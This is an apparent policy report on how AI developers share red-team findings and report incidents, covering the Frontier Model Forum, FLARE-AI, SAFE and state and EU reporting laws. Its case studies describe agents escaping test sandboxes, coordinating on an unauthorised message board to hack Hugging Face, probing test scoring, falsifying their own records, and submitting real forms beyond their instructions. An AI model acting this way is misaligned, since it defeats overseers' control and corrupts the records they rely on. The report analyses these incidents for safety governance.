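Both pools depend on large amounts of uniform data. Europe had more than 7.7 million flights in 2024, according to EASA (2025), while European airlines had three fatal accidents. Analysts can learn from ordinary flights because every flight produces the same kinds of readings, such as height and speed. If eight AI developers each recorded 20 serious near misses a year, they would have 160 records in total. A model trained on so few would probably learn little that applied to new cases, and it might memorise individual records.

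AI failures are also much harder to record in a table. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone attacks an AI agent. Such an incident can unfold over many reasoning steps, tool uses and changes to the agent's memory, so the report may need message histories, permissions, software versions and traffic between agents. According to the paper, there is no standard for such reports, and documented attacks on working systems are still relatively few.

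Inconsistent data causes trouble even in chemistry. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* points out that federated learning does not remove differences in terminology or test design, and an Amgen manager complained that varied formats weaken models for antibody drugs. Two AI near misses with the same cause could produce different answers in every field of a form, and only someone who read both accounts would see the connection.

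For incidents and near misses, AI developers should look first to aviation's reporting system. Its reports combine fixed fields, such as the type of event and a risk rating, with a free-text account of what happened, and trained people read them. Kinders describes plans to speed up the reading with a language model that extracts data from incoming reports. AI developers could do the same, but they would need an extra precaution, because a report about an attack may contain text written to manipulate a language model, and that text could also manipulate the model reading the report.

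AI developers could use MELLODDY's techniques for more limited purposes. If each of eight developers has had one near miss of the same type, they could use a secure sum to learn that there were eight in total, without any of them revealing its own. They would have to agree on the type beforehand, and the total would not explain the cause, but they would know which type of near miss to investigate. Federated learning might suit blocked attempts to misuse models, because large developers probably record many of these in similar formats. They could train a shared filter on these records without sharing their users' messages.

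Sharing incident reports is still easier for airlines than it would be for AI developers. Airlines compete mainly on fares and routes and fly aircraft that someone else designed, so a report about a faulty Airbus may embarrass Airbus more than the airline. An AI developer would be reporting a failure in a product it designed itself. A third party would also struggle to hire independent staff, because most people who understand these systems work for one of the developers.

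Fast reporting also matters more for AI. Under the European aviation rules, an authority may not hear about an event for six days, and an attack on a model could spread widely in that time. Developers could shorten the first deadline to a day, ask only for a brief alert, and keep aviation's 30-day deadline for reporting the cause. An engineer who is still repairing a model can describe what happened in three sentences, even if she does not yet know why.

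## The Frontier Model Forum: how AI developers share red-team findings now

Six AI developers already share red-team findings under a private agreement that is much simpler than either European pool. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in March 2025 as members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. These direct rivals now send each other details of attacks on AI models, but the Forum has published so little about the results that outsiders cannot tell how much safer the models have become.

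### Three categories and nine uses

The Forum started cautiously, by sharing material its members were publishing anyway. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it briefed researchers at the other companies on jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) that Anthropic had found and on threats that OpenAI had described.

The agreement also covers voluntary sharing of confidential information in three categories. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Threats are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, so a member might share who is trying this and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

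Red-team findings fit the first category, and dangerous-capability test results fit the third. Near misses fit less well. If an agent nearly escapes from its test environment without anyone attacking it, its developer could share this under model autonomy. But none of the categories covers what went wrong in the developer's own procedures, which may be what other developers most need to know.

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Suppose developer A has sent developer B the 400 jailbreak prompts.

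| Permitted use | What B might do with A's prompts |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Work out who uses such attacks and how to recognise them |
| Safe development of models | Train its model to refuse them |
| Incident response | Plan what to do if someone uses one on its service |
| Model evaluations | Add them to its safety tests |
| Safeguards | Improve the filter that blocks dangerous requests |
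| Safety research | Study why one method defeats several models |
| Safety guidance | Revise its internal rules for releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for accounts that send similar prompts |
| Vulnerability assessments | Check its own products for the same weakness |

Every use must serve safety or security, so B could not advertise that its model resists an attack that defeats A's. The second use explicitly includes generating synthetic data, so B may write thousands of variations on A's prompts and train its model on them. This should improve B's defences, but B then holds many more attacks than A sent, and the brief does not cover how long B may keep them.

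### The same promise as in Catena-X, with fewer public rules

Catena-X's usage policies also limit what a recipient may do with data. In both schemes, recipients promise to respect the limits, but software cannot enforce that promise. The schemes differ mainly in the arrangements around it.

| Matter | Catena-X | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | The provider chooses them for each offer | The same nine uses cover everything shared |
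| Contract terms | Public | Private, with a public summary |
| Software | Outside bodies certify it | The Forum has built a system but published no standards for it |
| Use within a corporate group | Allowed if the purpose requires it, unless the parties agree otherwise | No public rule |
| Violations | A reporting mailbox and possible loss of access | No public procedure |

Some of these rules may exist in the private agreement. Six companies whose lawyers negotiated the text need a public rulebook less than a thousand car suppliers do. But a developer that wants to join cannot find out what it would have to promise, and a government cannot judge whether the protections are adequate. The Forum could publish the contract at little risk, because doing so would reveal no attacks.

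The lack of certification is a more serious gap. A thief who broke into one member's systems might find jailbreaks from the other five, so each member depends on the security of the weakest. Nothing public indicates that members must store one another's findings to a common standard or let an outsider inspect their storage. The lack of a rule on corporate groups also matters, because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have large businesses outside AI safety.

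### What the Forum has achieved

By February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker (for example, a question about how a virus spreads). In May the Forum added that shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

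The jailbreak repositories are the most important of these results. A repository is much like A's file of 400 prompts, so rival developers have already done what the earlier examples imagined. The claim comes from the Forum itself, but its six members would know if it were false.

The Forum has not published how many findings members shared, how quickly they shared them or how many models they repaired as a result, and it has announced no independent review. Readers therefore can't tell from the Forum's statements how useful the exchanges were. Members might have shared 300 new jailbreaks within days of finding them, half of which also worked on another member's model, or one company might have supplied nearly everything, in the form of old prompts that the others already blocked.

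As of June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three publications about the scheme. Outsiders would learn much more from yearly totals for all six members combined, which would not give away an attack or expose any one company. The Forum could also publish the typical time from discovery to sharing, and from sharing to repair.

One outside test suggests that Forum membership has not brought members' safeguards to the same level. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers, measured what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under $300. Google had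 belonged to the sharing agreement for 16 months by then. The test does not show that the Forum failed, because a company can receive every warning and still choose not to spend the money or inconvenience its users. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already use, so for some companies the obstacle may be adopting defences more than learning about them.

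Developers also need to agree on which findings are urgent. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Forum proposed a common severity rating for jailbreaks in November 2026. The rating is based on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Anthropic has also published an early draft of a severity framework, developed with its partners in Project Glasswing. That programme gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest hacking model so they can secure their software. With a common rating, members could agree to share the worst jailbreaks within a day and leave minor ones for a monthly file.

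### Sharing information about copycats

In April 2026 the Forum's channel gained a more commercial use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies had begun using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copy their models. In this kind of copying, called distillation, a competitor collects large numbers of a model's answers and trains its own model on them, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently.

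Rivals have an obvious reason to cooperate on this. If OpenAI blocks a group of accounts that are harvesting answers, the people behind them can move to Anthropic. The copying hurts every company, so they all benefit when one of them identifies a culprit. A company that reports a jailbreak of its own model gets no such immediate benefit.

This use also stretches the agreement's restriction to safety and security. Harvesting a model's answers in breach of a company's terms could count as a threat under the agreement, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the companies are also protecting their sales. If members can treat any harm to their business as a security matter, the list of nine permitted uses restricts sharing much less than it seems to. The think tank FDD argued in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) that such cooperation would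 need more explicit government oversight to go further, partly because of competition law, which a later section covers.

### Should sharing trigger a duty to report?

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, and participants both give and receive information. An incident report normally goes one way, to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition. The Forum told a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory reporting. It also warns that companies would share less if a sharing scheme accidentally created a duty to report.

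If a law required developers to report serious weaknesses within 15 days of learning about them, a message from one member could start that period for another. For example, developer A might tell the other members about a jailbreak, and developer B might discover that it works on B's model too. B's lawyers might then want its engineers to stop reading such messages, and A's lawyers might advise against sending them.

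The warning is reasonable, but the Forum's members would themselves have to report, so they have an interest in narrow reporting duties. If the law exempted everything a company had shared with other members, a developer could avoid telling the government about a serious incident by telling its rivals first. A better rule would keep existing duties and stop authorities from treating a message to other members as a report or an admission. European aviation law already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with similar limits on authorities.

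The Forum thinks voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than mandatory ones, because very broad reporting duties would bury serious reports under minor ones. It also objects to deadlines that leave no time to find the cause of an incident. Aviation avoids this problem by setting separate deadlines for the first report and the analysis.

### FLARE-AI: one report for many developers

Researchers outside the six companies also find jailbreaks, but they cannot use the Forum's channel and have to report to each developer separately. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes this as one of the main faults of the current system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting forms from developers, security bodies and public databases for the paper, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including one from the Forum.

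The forms had little in common. The shortest had 7 fields and the longest 53, and only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Most had a field for the model's name but not for details such as its version or the product the reporter used it in, although developers need these details to fix the flaw. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on three companies' models would have to report it in three different formats.

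Longpre and colleagues found "little evidence" that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. They studied reporting systems, not the Forum members' private exchanges, and held their consultations between June and August 2025, only months after members signed the agreement. Members may therefore have shared more than the study could detect. A developer outside the Forum would still have heard nothing unless the researcher who found the weakness contacted it directly.

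Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Even a report that reaches the right company may achieve little. Developers listen to FAR.AI, but they dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for fixes and do not promise to act.

FLARE-AI is also the name of the open-source system that Longpre and colleagues built to reduce this work. A researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions:

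1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intentions use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If she answers yes to the third question, the system directs her to the proper authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise she fills in 6 to 30 fields, depending on her answers and how much detail she wants to give. The system produces a report that other software can read, suggests recipients based on the models she names, and sends it to the developers, agencies and databases she selects. By default it keeps no copy, so there is no central store of attacks to steal.

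Security researchers tried early versions of the system on flaws they had already found, and several organisations have committed to accepting the reports. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. The researcher also has to choose who receives the report. If she has tested only one model and sends the report only to its developer, other developers still rely on that developer to warn them.

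### A sharing centre, SAFE and a Standards Authority

Other proposals would involve more organisations in sharing. Gekker and colleagues suggested the oldest model, a sharing centre like those in banking and energy. A member that suffers an attack tells the centre's analysts, who check the report, remove the victim's name and warn other members. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked such sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness, lower than they ranked it for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business, although its examples do not include a sharing centre.

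The Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, is a more detailed proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of over 120 organisations launched by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced it on 4 August 2026 (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). Organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses to SAFE, which would notify anyone affected and analyse the causes. It would then publish what others could use, such as tests and detection rules, so they would not need the original report.

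SAFE would cover the near misses that don't fit neatly into the Forum's categories. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that these would be SAFE's most valuable reports. He also pointed out that such behaviour, unlike a flaw in ordinary software, often has no simple fix. An explanation of the cause is therefore more useful than a list of attack prompts.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body closer to a regulator, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It is modeled on FINRA, through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself, and the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models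 before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but they decided to go ahead without the government after a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is also a Forum member, disagreed and reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

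| Question | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (proposed) | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | Six developers, with more planned | Organisations using open or proprietary AI | Three founders; other members undecided |
| What leaves the owner? | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | Accounts of incidents and near misses | Incident reports in a standard form |
| What binds the recipient? | Nine permitted uses | Confidentiality rules still in draft | Not yet public |
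| Who checks? | No public outside check | An independent governing body | Certified auditors |
| Why contribute? | Other members' findings | Warnings and tested defences | Perhaps credibility with governments and customers |

Neither new body seems to have started work. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments in September. That month the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, announced that the alliance had joined it, so SAFE now has a host organization but is not yet a working service. The Standards Authority's founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A web search found no later announcement that either had opened.

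The Authority could make up for what the Forum lacks, since certified auditors could inspect how members store and use each other's findings. But the Authority's founders have not said what it could do to a company that breaks the rules. If it can only publish standards, developers can ignore the ones they dislike, and the Authority would have no government backing to enforce them.

### Six members or many more?

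In February 2026 the Forum was planning to pilot information sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It is also exploring how to share information with governments, which its founding mandate called for in 2023.

Keeping the group small reduces leaks. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking a particular jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with five recipients and 70% with 120. Trust is also easier among a few companies whose safety teams know each other. An engineer who has seen someone at another company handle one finding carefully will be more willing to send the next.

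An attacker needs only one model that will help. If six developers block a jailbreak and a seventh has never heard of it, the attacker can use the seventh's model. The six have protected their own reputations, but the public may be little safer. xAI is not a Forum member, and FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 shows that a capable model with weak safeguards can come from outside the group. Wider sharing would help less with models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot repair copies people already have.

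A closed group can also give its members an advantage over outsiders. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this argument about unpublished White House rules for reviewing new models, which large companies had seen while open-source developers had mostly been left out. The Forum's members similarly receive test data and guidance that a newcomer would have to develop alone. If regulators later expected every developer to follow the Forum's practices, newcomers would have to meet a standard they had no part in writing.

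Sharing information about attacks creates most of the risk of leaks, but incumbents benefit as much from access to rules, guidance and early warnings. The Forum could therefore publish its contract and admission criteria now, and send general warnings to any developer with a suitable model. It could share jailbreak texts only with companies whose security an outside assessor has checked. A neutral evaluator could test other developers' models and give them the results, and a developer whose model did badly would have a good reason to pass the security check.

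## The Hugging Face break-in: what incident reporting passed on to other developers

Outsiders can follow much of what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because both companies and a team of outside investigators published accounts. Outsiders can rarely trace the warnings that members of the Frontier Model Forum send each other. Other developers seem to have learned mainly from the published accounts. California did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and European law did not require it to share the lessons with other developers.

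### Who learned what, and from whom

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a test OpenAI ran to see how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. Some agents, including some running on a model OpenAI had not released, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without any human instruction to do so.

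OpenAI later gave access to two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | OpenAI | Some of its agents were behaving irregularly | OpenAI detected it |
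| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | An autonomous AI agent had broken in | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it |
| July | European Commission | OpenAI's agents were involved | OpenAI told it, reportedly before telling the public |
| 21 July | The public, including other developers | The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test | OpenAI announced it |
| 26 August | The public, including other developers | How the agents had cooperated, and why | The investigators' report |

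OpenAI's announcement seems to have prompted other companies to check their own records. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that, ten days after the announcement, Anthropic said its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Meta has since also disclosed unauthorised access by its agents.

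An engineer at another company needs very little information to run a search like this. Once she knows that agents can leave a closed test and attack a real business, she can check her own test logs for outside connections. Being able to run such a search is the clearest benefit to other developers visible to outsiders so far, and it came from a voluntary public statement.

### What the investigators added

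The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were using an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

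According to early accounts, including Arnold and Llerena's, the agents broke in to steal the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. The first explanation suggests that other developers should secure their answers, and the second suggests that they should check their tasks. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They also expected a strict check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not built one. Any developer can look for impossible tasks in its own tests without learning how the attack worked.

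The agents also studied how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsified passages. A developer that relies on such records to catch misbehaviour now has good reason to keep a second set that its agents cannot access.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of its own infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. Other developers therefore learned a lot from the investigation about what the agents did, but very little about why OpenAI failed to stop them sooner.

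Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have this worry. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

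### Why California did not require a report

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at that office, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold".

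Arnold and Llerena's analysis of the law suggests why. Three of its four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it has three conditions:

1. The model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
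2. It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. The way it did so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

On the first condition, Arnold and Llerena could not tell in July whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The second condition was probably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, since the break-in fell far short of mass injury or destruction.

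The investigators' findings about falsified records bear on that first condition, but they appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. A developer with 15 days to decide whether it must report will often lack such evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are meant to produce this kind of information, so the duty to report should not depend on already having it.

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI developer. That is sensible for a stolen laptop or an ordinary intrusion into a company's email, but in this case the AI was the attacker. The state would have learned little even from a mandatory report, because existing state laws require not much more than a date and a brief summary.

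Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. It would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and since the break-in they have called for a stronger SB 53.

### What OpenAI's notice to Europe set in motion

OpenAI also informed the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. A Commission official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported their incidents before making them public. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can now order corrective measures, ask a company to withdraw a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever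 is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The notice led to contact between OpenAI and the AI Office, and eventually to formal requests for information. In October the Commission disclosed that it had sent these requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

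The notice did not trigger an independent investigation, and OpenAI did not have to tell other developers what it had learned. The think tank GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) that the EU's rules require neither.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such cases. It exempts research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The legal news service MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

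OpenAI's handling of two other incidents shows how unsettled the rules are. It filed a formal report after thousands of its agents allegedly took over a German website in May. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* calls this the first serious incident report since enforcement began and notes that it does not automatically lead to enforcement. OpenAI filed no formal report about the other incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains that the law does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

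### The duties as they now stand

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Must the developer tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Physical harm, catastrophe or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, sooner if harm is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition | 72 hours | The state, which has set up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents | No |
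| EU AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No |
| US federal guidance | A control incident or near miss (voluntary) | None fixed by law | Federal agencies | No, but it encourages public sharing |

Governor Kathy Hochul announced New York's deadline when she signed the original bill in December 2025. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face break-in might have fallen below the threshold in all three states.

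The EU's voluntary code of practice sets out in more detail how developers can meet their duty under the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the code's deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The first report may leave gaps if the developer states what it does not yet know. It should also include any patterns that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. A regulator may therefore learn of near misses, but usually only after a serious incident has followed.

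Governments can pass on the information they receive, though some face restrictions. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws limit states' sharing of information about companies' internal use of their models. The EU may exchange confidential information with other countries only under a confidentiality agreement. None of these routes delivers information directly to another developer's engineers.

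### A federal definition of a control incident

In October three US agencies published a definition that fits the break-in much better than California's. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers the training and testing of what the administration calls "super intelligence" agents. In a control incident, as the guidance defines it, an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and thereby undermines its operator's limits or safeguards, even if no outside party is affected. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

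By this definition, the OpenAI case was already an incident when agents that were supposed to be isolated began to organise through the message board, days before they attacked Hugging Face. A near miss might be a monitor stopping an agent that has found an open route to the internet but not yet used it.

The definition excludes actions that result from an attacker's instructions, such as a jailbreak, so it leaves out most of the Forum's red-team findings. A complete scheme for AI developers would need records of both kinds of action.

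Other definitions depend on harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper that studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries, calls an event a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not. If an agent escaped from a test and did no damage, the escape would be an incident under the federal definition and a near miss under this one. Two developers that experienced the same events could therefore report very different numbers of incidents, and their reports could not be reliably compared or combined without a shared definition.

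The last three of the guidance's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. No separate practice covers warning other developers, so they would have to wait for the information to be made public. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the guidance also recommends that companies preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting.

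All of this is voluntary. A White House task force said in October that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, and then asked a defence official, Emil Michael, to design the disclosure process.

### Ten weeks before anyone noticed

A reporting deadline has little effect if the developer does not notice the incident. On 18 July an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected this about ten weeks later, in late September, and informed the police in early October, perhaps one or two weeks after detection. The police called the delay "unacceptable". A 15-day limit that started at detection would have shortened the delay very little.

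The model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody passed it on for investigation, so the police did not raise the alarm either. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected its intruder within days.

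Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other episodes. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one such application in May and nineteen in August, none of which the government had processed when the problem was discovered.

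If Anthropic had caught the application in May, it might have prevented the other nineteen. An early warning could also have helped any other developer whose agents were practising on web forms that summer, and would have given away no secrets. Another company could start checking if it were told only "Our agent submitted a real form when the practice copy failed." By October, Anthropic had turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

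### Broader duties and the objections to them

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara in September, makes seven recommendations for reporting laws:

1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
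6. Encourage candid early reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect companies that report from some legal consequences.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry.

Only the last would directly require someone to inform other developers, but it depends on the others, because nobody can share lessons from an incident that the law doesn't cover or from records that have been deleted. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU law requires operators of some AI systems to keep logs for at least six months, and that this may be too short when an attacker has corrupted an agent gradually. Six months would have covered the police tip, but a problem that first appeared in training could easily be older.

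The main objection to broad reporting duties is that they would produce too many reports. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments. If one agent in a thousand probed a barrier it should have left alone, a single experiment could produce dozens of near misses. A law could avoid this by requiring individual reports only for near misses in which an agent defeated at least one safeguard, plus a quarterly count of the rest.

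Reporting also takes time from the people fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the company send a simple notice first and a full report after it has dealt with the event. They think the full report could have a relaxed timetable for many incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. That may suit a regulator, but other developers need the notice quickly because they may be running the same kind of test that week.

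A duty to report what a company finds can also discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, which gives companies a reason to skip the assessment. Matias and Zhang see a similar incentive to avoid reporting in New York's law. Anthropic found the police tip because it looked. A company with weaker monitoring would have had nothing to report and no bad publicity. Broader reporting duties should therefore come with minimum standards for monitoring.

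Matias and Zhang also think the state laws are too narrow because they apply only to developers of models that took enormous computing power to train. A smaller model can do a lot of damage when it runs as an agent with access to tools. If people download a model and run it themselves, its developer may never see the incident, so reports would have to come from the companies that deploy it.

### One incident report at three levels

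A developer could divide an incident report by field and decide separately who may see each field. Much of the conflict over reporting comes from treating a report as a single document that a reader sees either in full or not at all. Suppose developer A is testing 2,000 agents that should have no contact with each other. On 3 March, 40 of them start leaving notes in a shared internal service, and on 4 March six of them reach another company's server. A monitor raises an alarm on 5 March, but the engineer on duty thinks it is false, and A doesn't stop the test until 6 March.

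| Who can read it | Fields | What A would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | Summary, dates, type of safeguard that failed, what to check | Isolated agents exchanged notes through a shared service and reached an outside server. The test ran for two more days. Check whether your agents can write to services that they only need to read. |
| Vetted developers | Software and setting at fault, order of events, signs to look for in logs, task and scoring instructions, repair | The name of the service, the setting that let agents write to it, a search rule that finds such notes, the two tasks that were impossible, and the result of a retest |
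| Investigator only | Full transcripts, the model, training data, internal messages, names, the other company's data | The alarm of 5 March, the engineer's message dismissing it, and access to the model to repeat the test |

The first level omits the detail another developer would need to reproduce the failure. Developers who read it may also assume, as A did, that their own agents are properly isolated. But this level can be shared within a day or two, and the companies' searches after OpenAI's announcement suggest that a short summary can be enough to uncover similar incidents.

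Vetted developers can run the search rule on their own logs, copy the repair and test whether it works. They still have to trust A's account, because they cannot see whether A left out an earlier episode. Their version also omits the dismissed alarm, so they may conclude that a software setting caused the whole problem. A human decision may have left the other company's server exposed for an extra day, and this lesson would apply even to developers that use different software.

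The investigator can find that out. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. But investigators, who would know the most, cannot repair anyone's systems. For other developers to benefit, the investigator has to share its conclusions at the lower levels. A conclusion such as "staff dismissed the first alarm because the monitor had produced 30 false ones that week" can be shared without names or transcripts.

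OpenAI and METR have already used something like these levels. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The public version also states whether OpenAI made any unmarked cuts that were important to the conclusions. Every level should include such a statement so that readers know when something relevant is missing.

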